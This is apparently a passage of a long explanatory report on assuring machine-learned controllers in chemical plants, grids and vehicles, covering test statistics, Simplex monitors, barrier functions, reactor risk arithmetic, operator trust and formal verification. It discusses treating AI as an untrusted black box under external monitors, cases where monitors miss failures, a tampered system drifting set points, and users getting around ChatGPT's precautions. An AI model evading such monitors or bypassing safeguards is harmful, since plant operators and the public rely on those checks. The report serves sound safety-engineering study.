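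**The tests must resemble real use.** Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in the tests must be identical to the mix in service. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode. The supplier leaves maintenance out of the operating history, so that combination never appears in it. If the combination occurs now and then at a new site, the software will fail there despite a perfect history. For the reactor, a restart is the obvious danger. If restarts make up 1% of operation, 300 randomly chosen tests will include about three, and a controller that fails in 5% of restarts will probably pass all three. The company would need several hundred tests of restarts alone to say much about them.

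**The trials must be independent.** A controller that sets the valve every ten seconds makes 3,000 decisions in just over eight hours. If the plant was steady throughout, the company has tested only one situation. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated that when an assessor doubts that outcomes are independent, worst-case confidence at first rises with the number of successes but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes could mean only that conditions had stayed easy. A safer choice is to count each complete batch, from a fixed starting state to shutdown, as one trial.

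**Someone must judge every result correctly.** The formula assumes that no failure goes unnoticed and gets counted as a success. The records must also show what kind of failure occurred. A log might record only that the reactor's trip system made an error, and not whether it shut the reactor down needlessly or failed to shut it down. Salako and Muhammad found that such gaps can make even a cautious analysis too optimistic. In one example, after a single failure, an assessor who took the type of failure into account needed about a thousand times as many further successes to regain confidence as one who did not. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of further successes was enough to regain it.

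**The component must stay the same.** Fixing the weights only partly meets this condition, because the surroundings must stay the same too. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

### What retraining does to the evidence

When a network is retrained, its test series has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini observed that an attempted repair to conventional software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. They thought the only way to be confident that a repair had done no such harm was to run the program for a long time without a failure. This caution applies at least as strongly to a retrained network.

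If a company retrains its model every month, each version runs for only about 730 hours at one plant. Even if nothing goes wrong, that is too little operation to show a failure rate better than about one in ten days. ENEOS's 35-day trial has a similar problem, since a new version of the model went into use soon afterwards.

Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful if the new version closely resembles the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, worked out how much evidence an assessor can keep in a related case. Their example is a driverless car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer. From weather and traffic data, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under those assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones, and further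 winter driving added less and less.

The car's software stayed the same in that example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. Zhao and colleagues had already set up a similar calculation for a new version of a car's software. The difficulty is justifying the 90%. No record shows that a retrained network is at least as safe as its predecessor in the way that weather records can show that summer has less rain. Running both networks on the same stored cases would reveal some that the new one handles worse, but it wouldn't cover situations that nobody had stored.

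### Simulation and the search for rare failures

A trip can't safely be tested on 149 real runaway reactions, so most of the tests have to take place in a simulator. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had made very long test series feasible. The limit is then whether the test equipment and the program that identifies failures are correct. The National Academies warn of a gap between simulation and reality for components that learn from simulated data, and tests run in the same simulator can contain the same errors.

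A calculation by Strigini (2025) shows how much such doubts matter. If 90% of newly certified airliner types had an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% had a rate of 10⁻², a passenger on a new type would face an average risk of about 10⁻³, almost all of it due to the less safe 10%. The figures are hypothetical, but *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which safety assessments proved badly wrong.

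The same reasoning applies to the learned trip. Suppose it passes 30,000 simulated emergencies, which supports a PFD of 0.0001. The company is 95% sure that the simulator is realistic, and thinks that the PFD could be 0.1 if it is not:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

Ten times as many simulated tests would barely change this result. Comparing the simulator with measurements from the real reactor would help much more, although measurements taken near a runaway are scarce.

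Testers can also make simulation more efficient by concentrating on dangerous cases. In importance sampling, they simulate rare situations more often than they occur in operation, then correct for this in the results. If restarts make up 1% of operation but half of the simulated runs, each failure in a restart counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. This gives a more precise estimate from the same number of runs, provided the 1% figure is right. Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated methods like this typically need a validated simulation or very detailed data.

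Another approach is to have an algorithm search for the conditions under which the component performs worst. If it finds a failure, engineers can restrict the operating domain or retrain the network. But a search that finds no failures is poor evidence of how safe the component is. The company can't insert the number of attempts into the formula, because the algorithm did not select cases as they would arise in the plant.

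### Running in the shadow of the old system

In shadow mode, the component receives live data from the plant and its outputs are recorded, but they don't affect the plant. This avoids the simulator's errors, and the component's mistakes harm nobody.

How much testing and operating experience can prove depends on what the component does. When a learned trip runs in shadow mode and nobody intervenes, engineers can judge fairly easily whether it was right to raise an alarm or not, by checking whether the temperature went on to pass the danger point. If an operator or the conventional trip intervenes, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad discuss the same problem for driverless cars, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. They warn that such reconstructions depend on a model and may not settle the question.

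A year of shadow operation can show that the learned trip would rarely have shut the plant down without cause. It gives almost no evidence about the trip's PFD, because the reactor will probably have had no emergency that year.

A learned controller is harder to judge in shadow mode because its decisions don't affect the plant. If it recommends opening the valve to 0.6 while the PID rule opens it to 0.4, the next temperature reading reflects the PID rule's choice. Shadow mode could therefore miss a tendency to overcorrect and make the temperature swing. ENEOS's advisory phase came closer to a real test because operators entered the settings they accepted, but they rejected those they disliked.

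The component must eventually be allowed to act. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the circular problem this creates for driverless cars, where only large-scale deployment can supply the evidence needed to justify it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes starting small and letting each period of safe operation support a larger one. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a few copies will run for 100,000 hours in their first year. With strong prior assurance, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin, and the first year's record would then support a larger deployment in the second.

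The company could start by running a learned controller on one reactor, with a narrow range of valve openings and an experienced operator on watch. But it has the least evidence about the controller in these early stages, so it can accept the risk only if something other than the controller keeps a mistake from bursting the tank.

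## Can independent safeguards make an untrusted AI controller acceptable?

If a company can't show that its learned controller is safe, it can try to show that the equipment around it is. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) calls this the "safe use of AI" and distinguishes it from "safe AI", which requires evidence about the learned component itself.

They argue that testing alone can't provide the confidence a critical safety function needs, so assessors also have to understand or constrain how the AI works. That rules out the most capable networks, which are the ones companies most want to use. But companies seldom install AI to improve safety. ENEOS, for example, wanted to save steam. If conventional equipment keeps the plant safe, the AI only has to be good at saving steam, and nobody has to prove much about it.

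This approach also largely avoids the problem of retraining. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that a safeguard that makes no assumptions about the controller doesn't become harder to verify as the controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to verify it again each time the controller changes, so a company could retrain its network every month and keep the evidence for its safeguards.

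Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, take the strongest position. They consider it intractable to make opaque AI trustworthy from the inside, and want engineers to treat it as an untrusted black box with external checks and several layers of defence. Process engineers already think this way about ordinary controllers. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, writes that process safety assumes every operator, controller and sensor can eventually be wrong.

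Hobbs and colleagues intend such safeguards to increase confidence in safety, but they still want some confidence in the main controller. The reactor example below shows why.

### Four ways to guard the reactor

The reactor already has a **fixed trip**, which closes the feed valve at 160 °C. It doesn't use the AI's output, so it works the same way whatever the network has learned. However, it acts late and stops production each time.

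**An output limiter.** This sits between the AI and the cooling valve. If engineers allow openings from 0.2 to 0.9, the limiter calculates

valve opening = max(0.2, min(0.9, AI's output))

A limiter with a minimum valve opening of 0.2 raises an AI output of 0.05 to 0.2 and passes an output of 0.43 unchanged, which Hobbs and colleagues call clamping. Engineers can test this short rule thoroughly and add a limit on how fast the valve moves. But the limiter has no information about the tank, and an opening of 0.2 might be harmless in steady running but disastrous just after catalyst enters, as in the English accident. A range of openings that is safe at every moment may leave the AI almost nothing to optimise.

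In the Simplex design, an unverified advanced controller runs the plant most of the time. Engineers verify two other parts in advance: a simple baseline controller and a decision module that chooses which controller is in charge. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) traces this design to process control about 20 years earlier. For the reactor, the AI would be the advanced controller and the PID rule the baseline. The decision module reads the temperature every few seconds. It lets the AI set the valve unless the temperature is above a threshold, in which case it switches to the PID rule.

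The threshold has to leave time for the PID rule to work. If the tank can warm by at most 3 °C per minute and the PID rule needs four minutes to stop the rise, the temperature may climb by up to 12 °C after the handover. To keep the tank from exceeding 150 °C, the decision module must hand over by 138 °C. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer brake in time.

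The baseline controller can be much less efficient than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority, because the AI provides good performance but keeps control only while the monitor permits it.

In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in charge permanently after a handover, so a single false alarm would end the AI's benefits, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). That paper's version can return control to the neural network and retrains it during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design in which neither the AI nor the baseline controller needs to be verified. Before each command from the AI takes effect, the decision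 module calculates whether a backup plan would still keep the system safe afterwards. If not, it carries out the last plan that passed the check. The paper proves the design safe and reports that it prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

**A control barrier function.** A Simplex monitor switches abruptly from one controller to another. A barrier function instead corrects the AI's output by as little as safety requires. Engineers first write a formula for the distance from danger, here the gap between the tank's temperature T and a limit of 150 °C. They then require that the gap never shrinks too fast:

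warming rate ≤ 0.1 × (150 − T), in °C per minute

The tank may warm by at most 1 °C per minute at 140 °C and 0.1 °C per minute at 149 °C. If this rule always holds, a tank that starts below 150 °C never goes above it.

To enforce the rule, a filter needs a model of the reactor. Suppose the reaction would warm the tank by 2.2 °C per minute without cooling, and a fully open valve removes 4 °C per minute. With a valve opening u, the warming rate is 2.2 − 4u. At 140 °C this must be at most 1, so u must be at least 0.3. If the AI's output is 0.43, the filter leaves it alone, and if it is 0.1, the filter raises it to 0.3. (In a real reactor the water cools the jacket before it cools the tank, so the formula would have to include the jacket's temperature as well.)

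Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model. If scale in the pipes had halved the cooling, the filter would open the valve to 0.55 at 150 °C because its model predicts that the temperature would hold steady. The temperature would instead rise by 1.1 °C per minute and would still be rising when it reached the trip's limit of 160 °C. The trip would then close the feed, because it depends on a measured temperature and not on a model. A barrier function is therefore a good way to avoid needing the trip, but it does not justify removing the trip.

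### The reactor with an AI controller

With the PID controller, the reactor needed a trip with a PFD of 0.02, and a SIL 1 trip tested once a year achieved about 0.009. Now suppose the company installs an AI controller that fails dangerously 0.5 times a year instead of 0.1. The operator also comes to rely on the same AI for warnings. When the AI is wrong about the tank, the operator gets no warning, so the calculation can't give the operator any credit:

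AI control failure 0.5 per year × operator fails to respond 1 × relief valve fails 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻³ runaways per year

The tolerable frequency is still 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the trip needs a PFD of

2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (5 × 10⁻³) = 4 × 10⁻⁴

This is in the SIL 3 range. Although the existing trip is unchanged, it is too weak by a factor of about 22. With it, the tank would burst about once in 23,000 years, compared with a target of once in 500,000 years.

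Only a factor of five comes from the AI's extra failures. The other factor of ten comes from losing the operator, so the cheapest improvement may be to give the operator a conventional alarm with its own sensor. The company could also add a Simplex monitor. If that fails to hand over in time in one case out of ten, the results are:

| Design | Runaways per year before the trip | PFD the trip needs | Is the existing trip good enough? |
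|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller, separate alarm | 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 (SIL 1) | Yes |
| AI controller that also provides the warnings | 5 × 10⁻³ | 0.0004 (SIL 3) | No, by a factor of 22 |
| AI controller, separate alarm | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.004 (SIL 2) | No, by a factor of 2.2 |
| AI controller, separate alarm and monitor | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.04 (SIL 1) | Yes |

The configuration in the last row looks better than the original plant, but any common-cause failure among the monitor, alarm, trip and relief valve would reduce that advantage.

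Alternatively, the company could strengthen the trip. Two trips tested once a year would have a PFD of about 0.001, allowing for common-cause failures, which is still too high. Testing both every four months would reduce it to about 0.0003. The trip's program would also have to meet SIL 3 rules.

*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) considers a system with one complex channel that probably contains faults and another so simple that it may contain none. The chance that both fail is at most the chance that the complex channel fails multiplied by the chance that the simple one contains any fault. Engineers don't have to assume that the two channels fail independently, because a fault-free channel never fails, whatever the other does.

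For the reactor, this reasoning supports reducing the number of emergencies rather than building a stronger trip. An assessor who is 99% sure that the trip's program is perfect can multiply the rate of runaways before the trip acts by 0.01 to get an upper limit on the rate of runaways from program faults alone. If the AI also provides the warnings, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, 25 times the target. With the separate alarm and monitor, it is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is within the target. The limit is pessimistic because it assumes that a faulty program fails every time, but 99% confidence that a program is perfect is already a strong claim.

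The AI controller's rate of 0.5 dangerous failures a year, five times that of a PID controller, is an assumption, and a well-trained network might do better than the PID controller. But even the four-year ENEOS record can't rule out a rate of 0.5, because it supports at best a claim of fewer than 0.75 dangerous failures a year.

The calculation also treats every demand on the trip as equally difficult. The engineers chose the trip's limit and valve speed for ordinary faults. An AI that shut off the cooling at the worst moment of a batch could make the tank heat up faster than they had planned for, so the trip might act too late even if it had no faults.

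The reactor example supports the case that conventional safeguards can make an untrusted controller acceptable, but a company can't assume that its existing safeguards are strong enough.

### When there is no safe state

Safeguards can shut down a reactor, but they can't shut down an electricity grid, because a blackout is one of the accidents they are supposed to prevent. An aircraft in flight also has to keep flying. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes fail-safe systems, which enter a minimal-risk state, from fail-operational systems, which switch to a backup and carry on. Fail-degraded systems fall between the two and continue with reduced performance, as when a car slows down and alerts its driver.

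A backup can work well without a safe state if it only has to deal with a brief emergency. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This simple system was guarding a human pilot, but the method would be the same for a learned controller.

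Winther and Fredriksen consider a plant whose control system also has to keep it safe, with no separate safety function. If the company adds an AI and keeps the old control system as the backup, it has to show that:

1. The monitor detects trouble and hands over before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old system can avoid an unsafe condition once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old system fail.

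They prefer a plant with an independent safety function, but think this design is viable in many cases, depending on how fast the plant can change. In the reactor example, the monitor took control from the AI 12 °C below the 150 °C limit. If the tank could warm ten times faster, the monitor would need a margin of 120 °C and would have to take over at 30 °C. That is colder than the incoming feed, so the AI would never be in control.

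Past operation may not be good evidence for the second claim. An old controller's good record comes from running the plant all the time, mostly in calm conditions, but as a backup it would take over only when something had gone wrong. The AI may also have moved the plant into conditions that the old controller never handled. For example, if a grid operator used AI to run its power lines closer to their capacity, going back to the old method might overload some of them. The company would have to test the handover from the conditions that the AI actually creates.

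### Hazards that a simple monitor can't detect

A monitor can only check quantities it has data on. The HAZOP found that too much cooling lets unreacted chemicals build up in the tank. A monitor that reads only the temperature would classify the overcooled tank as very safe, but once the tank warmed up, the reaction could produce more heat than a fully open valve could remove. The barrier function above would have the same weakness, because no valve opening would satisfy its rule at that point. Engineers would have to measure or estimate the amount of unreacted chemical and include it in the formula.

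For some tasks, nobody knows how to write a simple check. Yang and Wang tested a monitor on a neural network that detects pedestrians in simulated driving. The network had to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the requirement didn't cover.

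Catching 29 out of 31 failures is useful but weak support for a safety claim. With so few failures, testers could be 95% confident only that the monitor misses fewer than about one in five, whereas SIL 1 requires fewer than one in ten. Yang and Wang call the two misses a gap in the specification and propose a further rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. But to apply this rule, the monitor would have to identify real pedestrians itself, which is the task the network was meant to perform.

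Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for perception may itself need AI, and ask for checkers that are different from the main system and demonstrably more reliable. But using AI in the guard brings back the problem their approach was meant to avoid, since they maintain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model of the world built by machine learning. If the guard and the main system both rely on machine learning, they may also make the same mistakes.

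Winther and Fredriksen think even cars could do without AI in their safety functions. A cable buried in the road could keep a car in its lane, and radar or laser sensors with simple rules could prevent collisions. But the cable would have to run under every road the car uses, and they acknowledge elsewhere that AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving. Their approach suits a chemical plant much better, since sensors can measure temperature, pressure and flow directly.

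### False alarms and slow damage

Winther and Fredriksen argue that if a plant has a good safety function, an AI that behaves unexpectedly is mostly a reliability problem, because it causes unnecessary shutdowns rather than accidents. That is largely true, but every shutdown brings a risky restart, like the one at Moerdijk, and frequent shutdowns give staff a reason to disable the trip. If the trip must have a PFD of 4 × 10⁻⁴, disabling it for three and a half hours a year uses up the whole allowance, even if the hardware never fails.

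False alarms from a monitor can have the same effect. Yang and Wang's monitor raised none in 100 ordinary drives, which they calculate is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% per drive. At 3.6% per batch, a reactor monitor would raise about 13 false alarms a year if the plant ran one batch a day. Shutting the plant down each time would be a serious problem, but handing control to the PID rule for an hour would hardly matter. Winther and Fredriksen therefore use the monitor and the old controller as a buffer, so that most of the AI's mistakes never reach the safety function.

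Koelemij wants the AI to have no authority to change trip settings, alter shutdown logic or bypass safeguards. That rule protects the trip from the AI, but the trip also needs protection from tired staff, which only management can provide. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry* suggests that good management can't be taken for granted. Havtil, which regulates safety in Norway's offshore petroleum industry, found examples of weak risk management in the development and use of AI, and reminded companies that its rules on safety barriers also apply to AI.

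An AI can also do harm without crossing a limit. Koelemij describes how a tampered system could gradually move set points, delay maintenance or change the priority of alarms. Each change would look plausible, but together they would bring the plant closer to an accident. A controller that nobody has tampered with could also do gradual harm by wearing out equipment. The score used to train the simulated reactor controller penalised large valve openings but not frequent movements, and a controller that adjusts its valve every ten seconds makes about three million adjustments a year. The PID rule uses the same valve when it takes over, so the wear could impair the backup too.

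Limiters and monitors that check one moment at a time won't detect this kind of damage. Engineers can limit valve movements per day, or count heating and cooling cycles and compare them with what the steel can withstand. Both rules are simple, but somebody has to think of them first, so this is another task for the hazard analysis.

### The operator as a safeguard

The usual assumption that an operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten describes a favourable case, in which the alarm works when the controller fails, the operator knows what to do, and there is enough time to do it. An AI controller can undermine all three conditions. It may provide the alarm itself, run the plant in ways the operator doesn't understand, and leave the operator with less practice.

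The published cases show people trusting AI too little as well as too much. Swissgrid's operators rarely used the recommendations, and the staff at ENEOS phoned to ask if they could switch the AI off. Neither reaction is clearly a mistake, but an operator who interrupts a good controller causes needless disturbances. An operator who has learned from months of good performance not to interrupt may leave a bad controller running.

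Some designers try to deal with both problems through the display. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that TenneT's GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against a range of options, whereas other tools give a single recommendation to accept or reject. The operator has to compare the options, which should make it harder to approve one without thinking. They also describe a proposed assistant for grid operators that raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. This would help with situations the AI recognises as difficult, but not with confident mistakes like the statue.

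There is little experimental evidence on whether such designs work. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose a framework for grids, railways and air traffic control but don't test it on operators. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) covers challenges and requirements in the same three fields but reports no experimental results. Neither provides a number that could replace the one in ten.

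In a simulator, researchers could give grid operators or train dispatchers a normal shift's work with an AI assistant, make a few of its recommendations dangerous, and count how many the participants accept. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than one in ten, the participants would have to catch about 30 dangerous recommendations without missing any. People who know they are in an experiment are probably still more alert than they would be on an ordinary night shift. A comparison group working without AI would show whether the assistant makes operators better or worse at noticing danger.

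### Could people run the plant by hand?

If the AI fails for longer than a few minutes, somebody or something else has to run the plant. A survey by the SANS Institute, a company that sells cybersecurity training, suggests that many sites are unprepared to do this by hand. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

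Senior executives were more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. All of them expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office computers, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many executives answered. He also notes that seven suppliers sponsored the research and that several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

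The 15% is hard to interpret because accounts differ on who the 696 respondents were. Zorz describes them as the people who would operate the manual controls, but Hinton describes them as security professionals, who may not know what the operators can do. That could explain why so many chose "don't know". An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, seems more encouraging. It found that 56% of organisations had a documented and rehearsed plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. But a plan to run at reduced capacity for a few hours would count towards that figure, and it might not last 48 hours.

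The survey also covered the loss of all central control. A plant that loses only its AI would normally still have its PID controllers, displays and alarms, so operators would have a much easier job than if they had lost all central control. This is a good reason to use a conventional controller as the backup rather than a person turning valves.

But people still have to supervise the conventional controller, and very few of them may have the necessary skills. In the SANS survey, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Only 29% tested their incident response plans at least once a year, and 16% had never formally tested them. These figures don't measure how much skill operators lose when AI takes over their work. A company can check for this loss at its own plant by switching the AI off for one shift every month, which would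 also show whether the PID controller can still run the reactor.

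## Can mathematical proof give stronger guarantees?

A proof about a controller's behaviour can cover every case in a stated range, including those nobody thought to test. But somebody must first describe the system in mathematics, and for a learned controller this means describing the reactor as well as the network.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI supply a quantitative guarantee that others can check. The proposal has three parts.

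1. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the reactor, it would contain equations for the tank's temperature, with ranges for anything that engineers don't know exactly.
2. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It could be absolute, such as "the tank never exceeds 150 °C", or a limit on probability, such as 2 × 10⁻⁶ bursts per year. Ideally, the public would help to decide what risk is acceptable.
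3. The verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification within the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than recovering them from their product. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, as long as a small, trusted program checks it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees than a proof for all inputs. The guarantee can be a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. They don't think testing alone is enough, partly because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

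*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) applies the idea to power grids. Operators can't tell exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep spare power stations running and waste renewable energy. Balancing supply and demand costs Britain's grid over £3 billion a year. AI could react in milliseconds and make better use of batteries, but tests could not cover every combination of heatwave, cloud and failed transformer. Dalrymple wants experts to turn requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations. An AI would then have to prove that its actions keep the grid within those limits, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone installed the system.

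### Bounding a network's output

Engineers can calculate limits on a network's output without trying every input. Suppose a tiny network controls the cooling valve between 140 and 150 °C. Its input x is 0 at 140 °C and 1 at 150 °C, and it has two neurons:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

valve opening = 0.5 + 0.4a − 0.6b

The company wants to prove that the opening is always at least 0.4. Over the whole range, a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5. The lowest conceivable opening combines the smallest a with the largest b:

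0.5 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2

This doesn't prove the requirement, but it doesn't show a violation either, because the smallest a occurs at 140 °C and the largest b at 150 °C, and the tank can't be at both temperatures at once.

Splitting the range in two solves the problem. From 140 to 145 °C, b is always 0, so the opening is at least 0.5. From 145 to 150 °C, a is at least 0.5 and b at most 0.5, so the opening is at least 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4. These two short calculations prove the requirement for every temperature in the range, whereas a thousand tests would leave the temperatures between them unchecked.

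Larger networks are much harder. Each neuron of this type is either at zero or active, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The best tools calculate tighter limits than the ones above and split the problem only where they need to.

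### What the tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe this year's, which used 553 networks and 3,618 problems. The tasks included:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller is stable in a given region |
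| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a given range of encounters |
| Component wear in aircraft | 60,000–262,000 | The predicted remaining life responds sensibly to changes in sensor readings |
| Power-flow planning | 4,000–680,000 | The plan doesn't break limits on voltage, generation or line loads by more than a tolerance when demand varies |
| Image recognition | 138 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label |

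The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (about 94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This success rate may not hold for industrial problems, because the main track contained only sets of problems that at least half of the teams had voted for. In a separate trial on six image networks, the same tool exceeded the 1,000-second limit per problem on 2,994 of 60,000 problems.

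A network's size is also a poor guide to how useful a proof about it is. The image network has 500,000 times as many parameters as the drone controller, but its proofs cover slightly altered versions of particular pictures. Proofs about whole regions of operation mostly involved small networks with few inputs. That suits the reactor, whose controller might need only a few temperature and pressure readings.

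The tools can be wrong. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof with each positive answer, which an independent program could check. An assessor should probably ask for such a proof before relying on a tool for a trip.

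### Adding the plant

A valve opening of at least 0.4 is useful only if it keeps the tank cool. Reachability analysis checks this by calculating all the states that the controller and plant can reach. It starts with a range of states, bounds the network's output over that range, and works out the range of states possible at the next step. It then repeats the process from the new range. If no range includes a dangerous state, the modelled system is safe for the period covered.

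In the earlier reactor model, the tank warms by 2.2 − 4u °C per minute at a valve opening u. Suppose the tank starts between 140 and 141 °C and the network sets the valve once a minute. The opening is between 0.50 and 0.54, so the tank warms by between 0.04 and 0.20 °C. Adding the lower limits together and the upper limits together gives a range of 140.04 to 141.20 °C after one minute.

The true range is narrower, from 140.20 to 141.04 °C, because the hottest tank also gets the most cooling. The crude calculation ignores this link, so its range widens by 16% in each of the first two minutes while the true range shrinks. After enough steps, it could no longer rule out overheating. Practical tools reduce this error by tracking how the valve opening depends on the temperature.

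Sometimes a proof doesn't have to follow the plant step by step. In this model, any tank between 140 and 145 °C gets 16% closer to 141.25 °C every minute, so it must settle there. Engineers call a quantity that always shrinks in this way, such as the distance from 141.25 °C, a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a complicated plant can be hard, but a computer can often check a proposed one much more easily.

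Sasaki and colleagues report on a yearly comparison of reachability tools, which in 2026 applied four tools to 12 problems. In one problem, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The car in front brakes, and the tools must show that the gap stays safe for five seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions. The proof covers a range of only 0.2 in the following car's starting speed. A manufacturer would need to cover many more starting conditions, and the equations account for air drag but not for hills or wet roads.

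### A statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee than a proof but works with networks of any size. It adds a margin of error to a network's predictions, based on how wrong the network was in earlier cases.

Suppose a network predicts the tank's temperature ten minutes ahead. Engineers collect 99 cases they didn't use in training and rank the network's errors on them from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 1.8 °C, they report each new prediction as a range of plus or minus 1.8 °C. If the next case is of the same kind as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95, which puts the true temperature inside the range. Engineers can make this argument without knowing how the network works.

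The 95% is an average over all cases. If restarts make up 1% of operation, the range could be wrong in every restart and still be right 95% of the time overall. Conformal prediction, like testing, also needs a lot of data to give a strict guarantee. A finite range guaranteed to be wrong at most once in 10,000 cases needs at least 9,999 calibration cases.

The method also depends on future cases resembling the calibration cases. An error margin calibrated in January would probably have been much too narrow for the power-station networks that had failed by April. Engineers could recalibrate the margin regularly, but it would still be out of date just after a sudden change, when an operator most needs to know how far to trust the prediction.

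Some verification tools now offer this method as a fallback. One entrant that Ladner and colleagues describe uses it for networks and inputs too large for its other methods, and its developers acknowledge that the resulting guarantees are only probabilistic.

### Does the proof cover the real plant?

The main objection to all these proofs is that they apply to a model of the plant. In the competition's drone problem, even the drone is represented by a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of flight. A proof of stability therefore applies to that network, and a real drone may behave differently. Dalrymple accepts that his guarantee holds only if the AI operates in conditions consistent with the model, and he would use runtime monitors to check that it does.

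Supporters can reply that engineers have always relied on models, and allow for errors by adding margins. Nobody loads a steel frame until it collapses before putting a reactor on it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. (Engineers presumably also learned a good deal from the collapses.)

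Proofs can include margins too. If scale might build up in the reactor's pipes, engineers can replace the cooling power of 4 °C per minute with a range. For any constant value between 3.5 and 4, a tank that starts between 140 and 141 °C settles between 141.25 and 143.2 °C. Below about 3.15, the proof fails because the network never opens the valve beyond 0.7, which is then too little to stop the tank warming. The company would learn before installation that its controller can't cope with losing more than about a fifth of the cooling, although a fully open valve could handle a larger loss.

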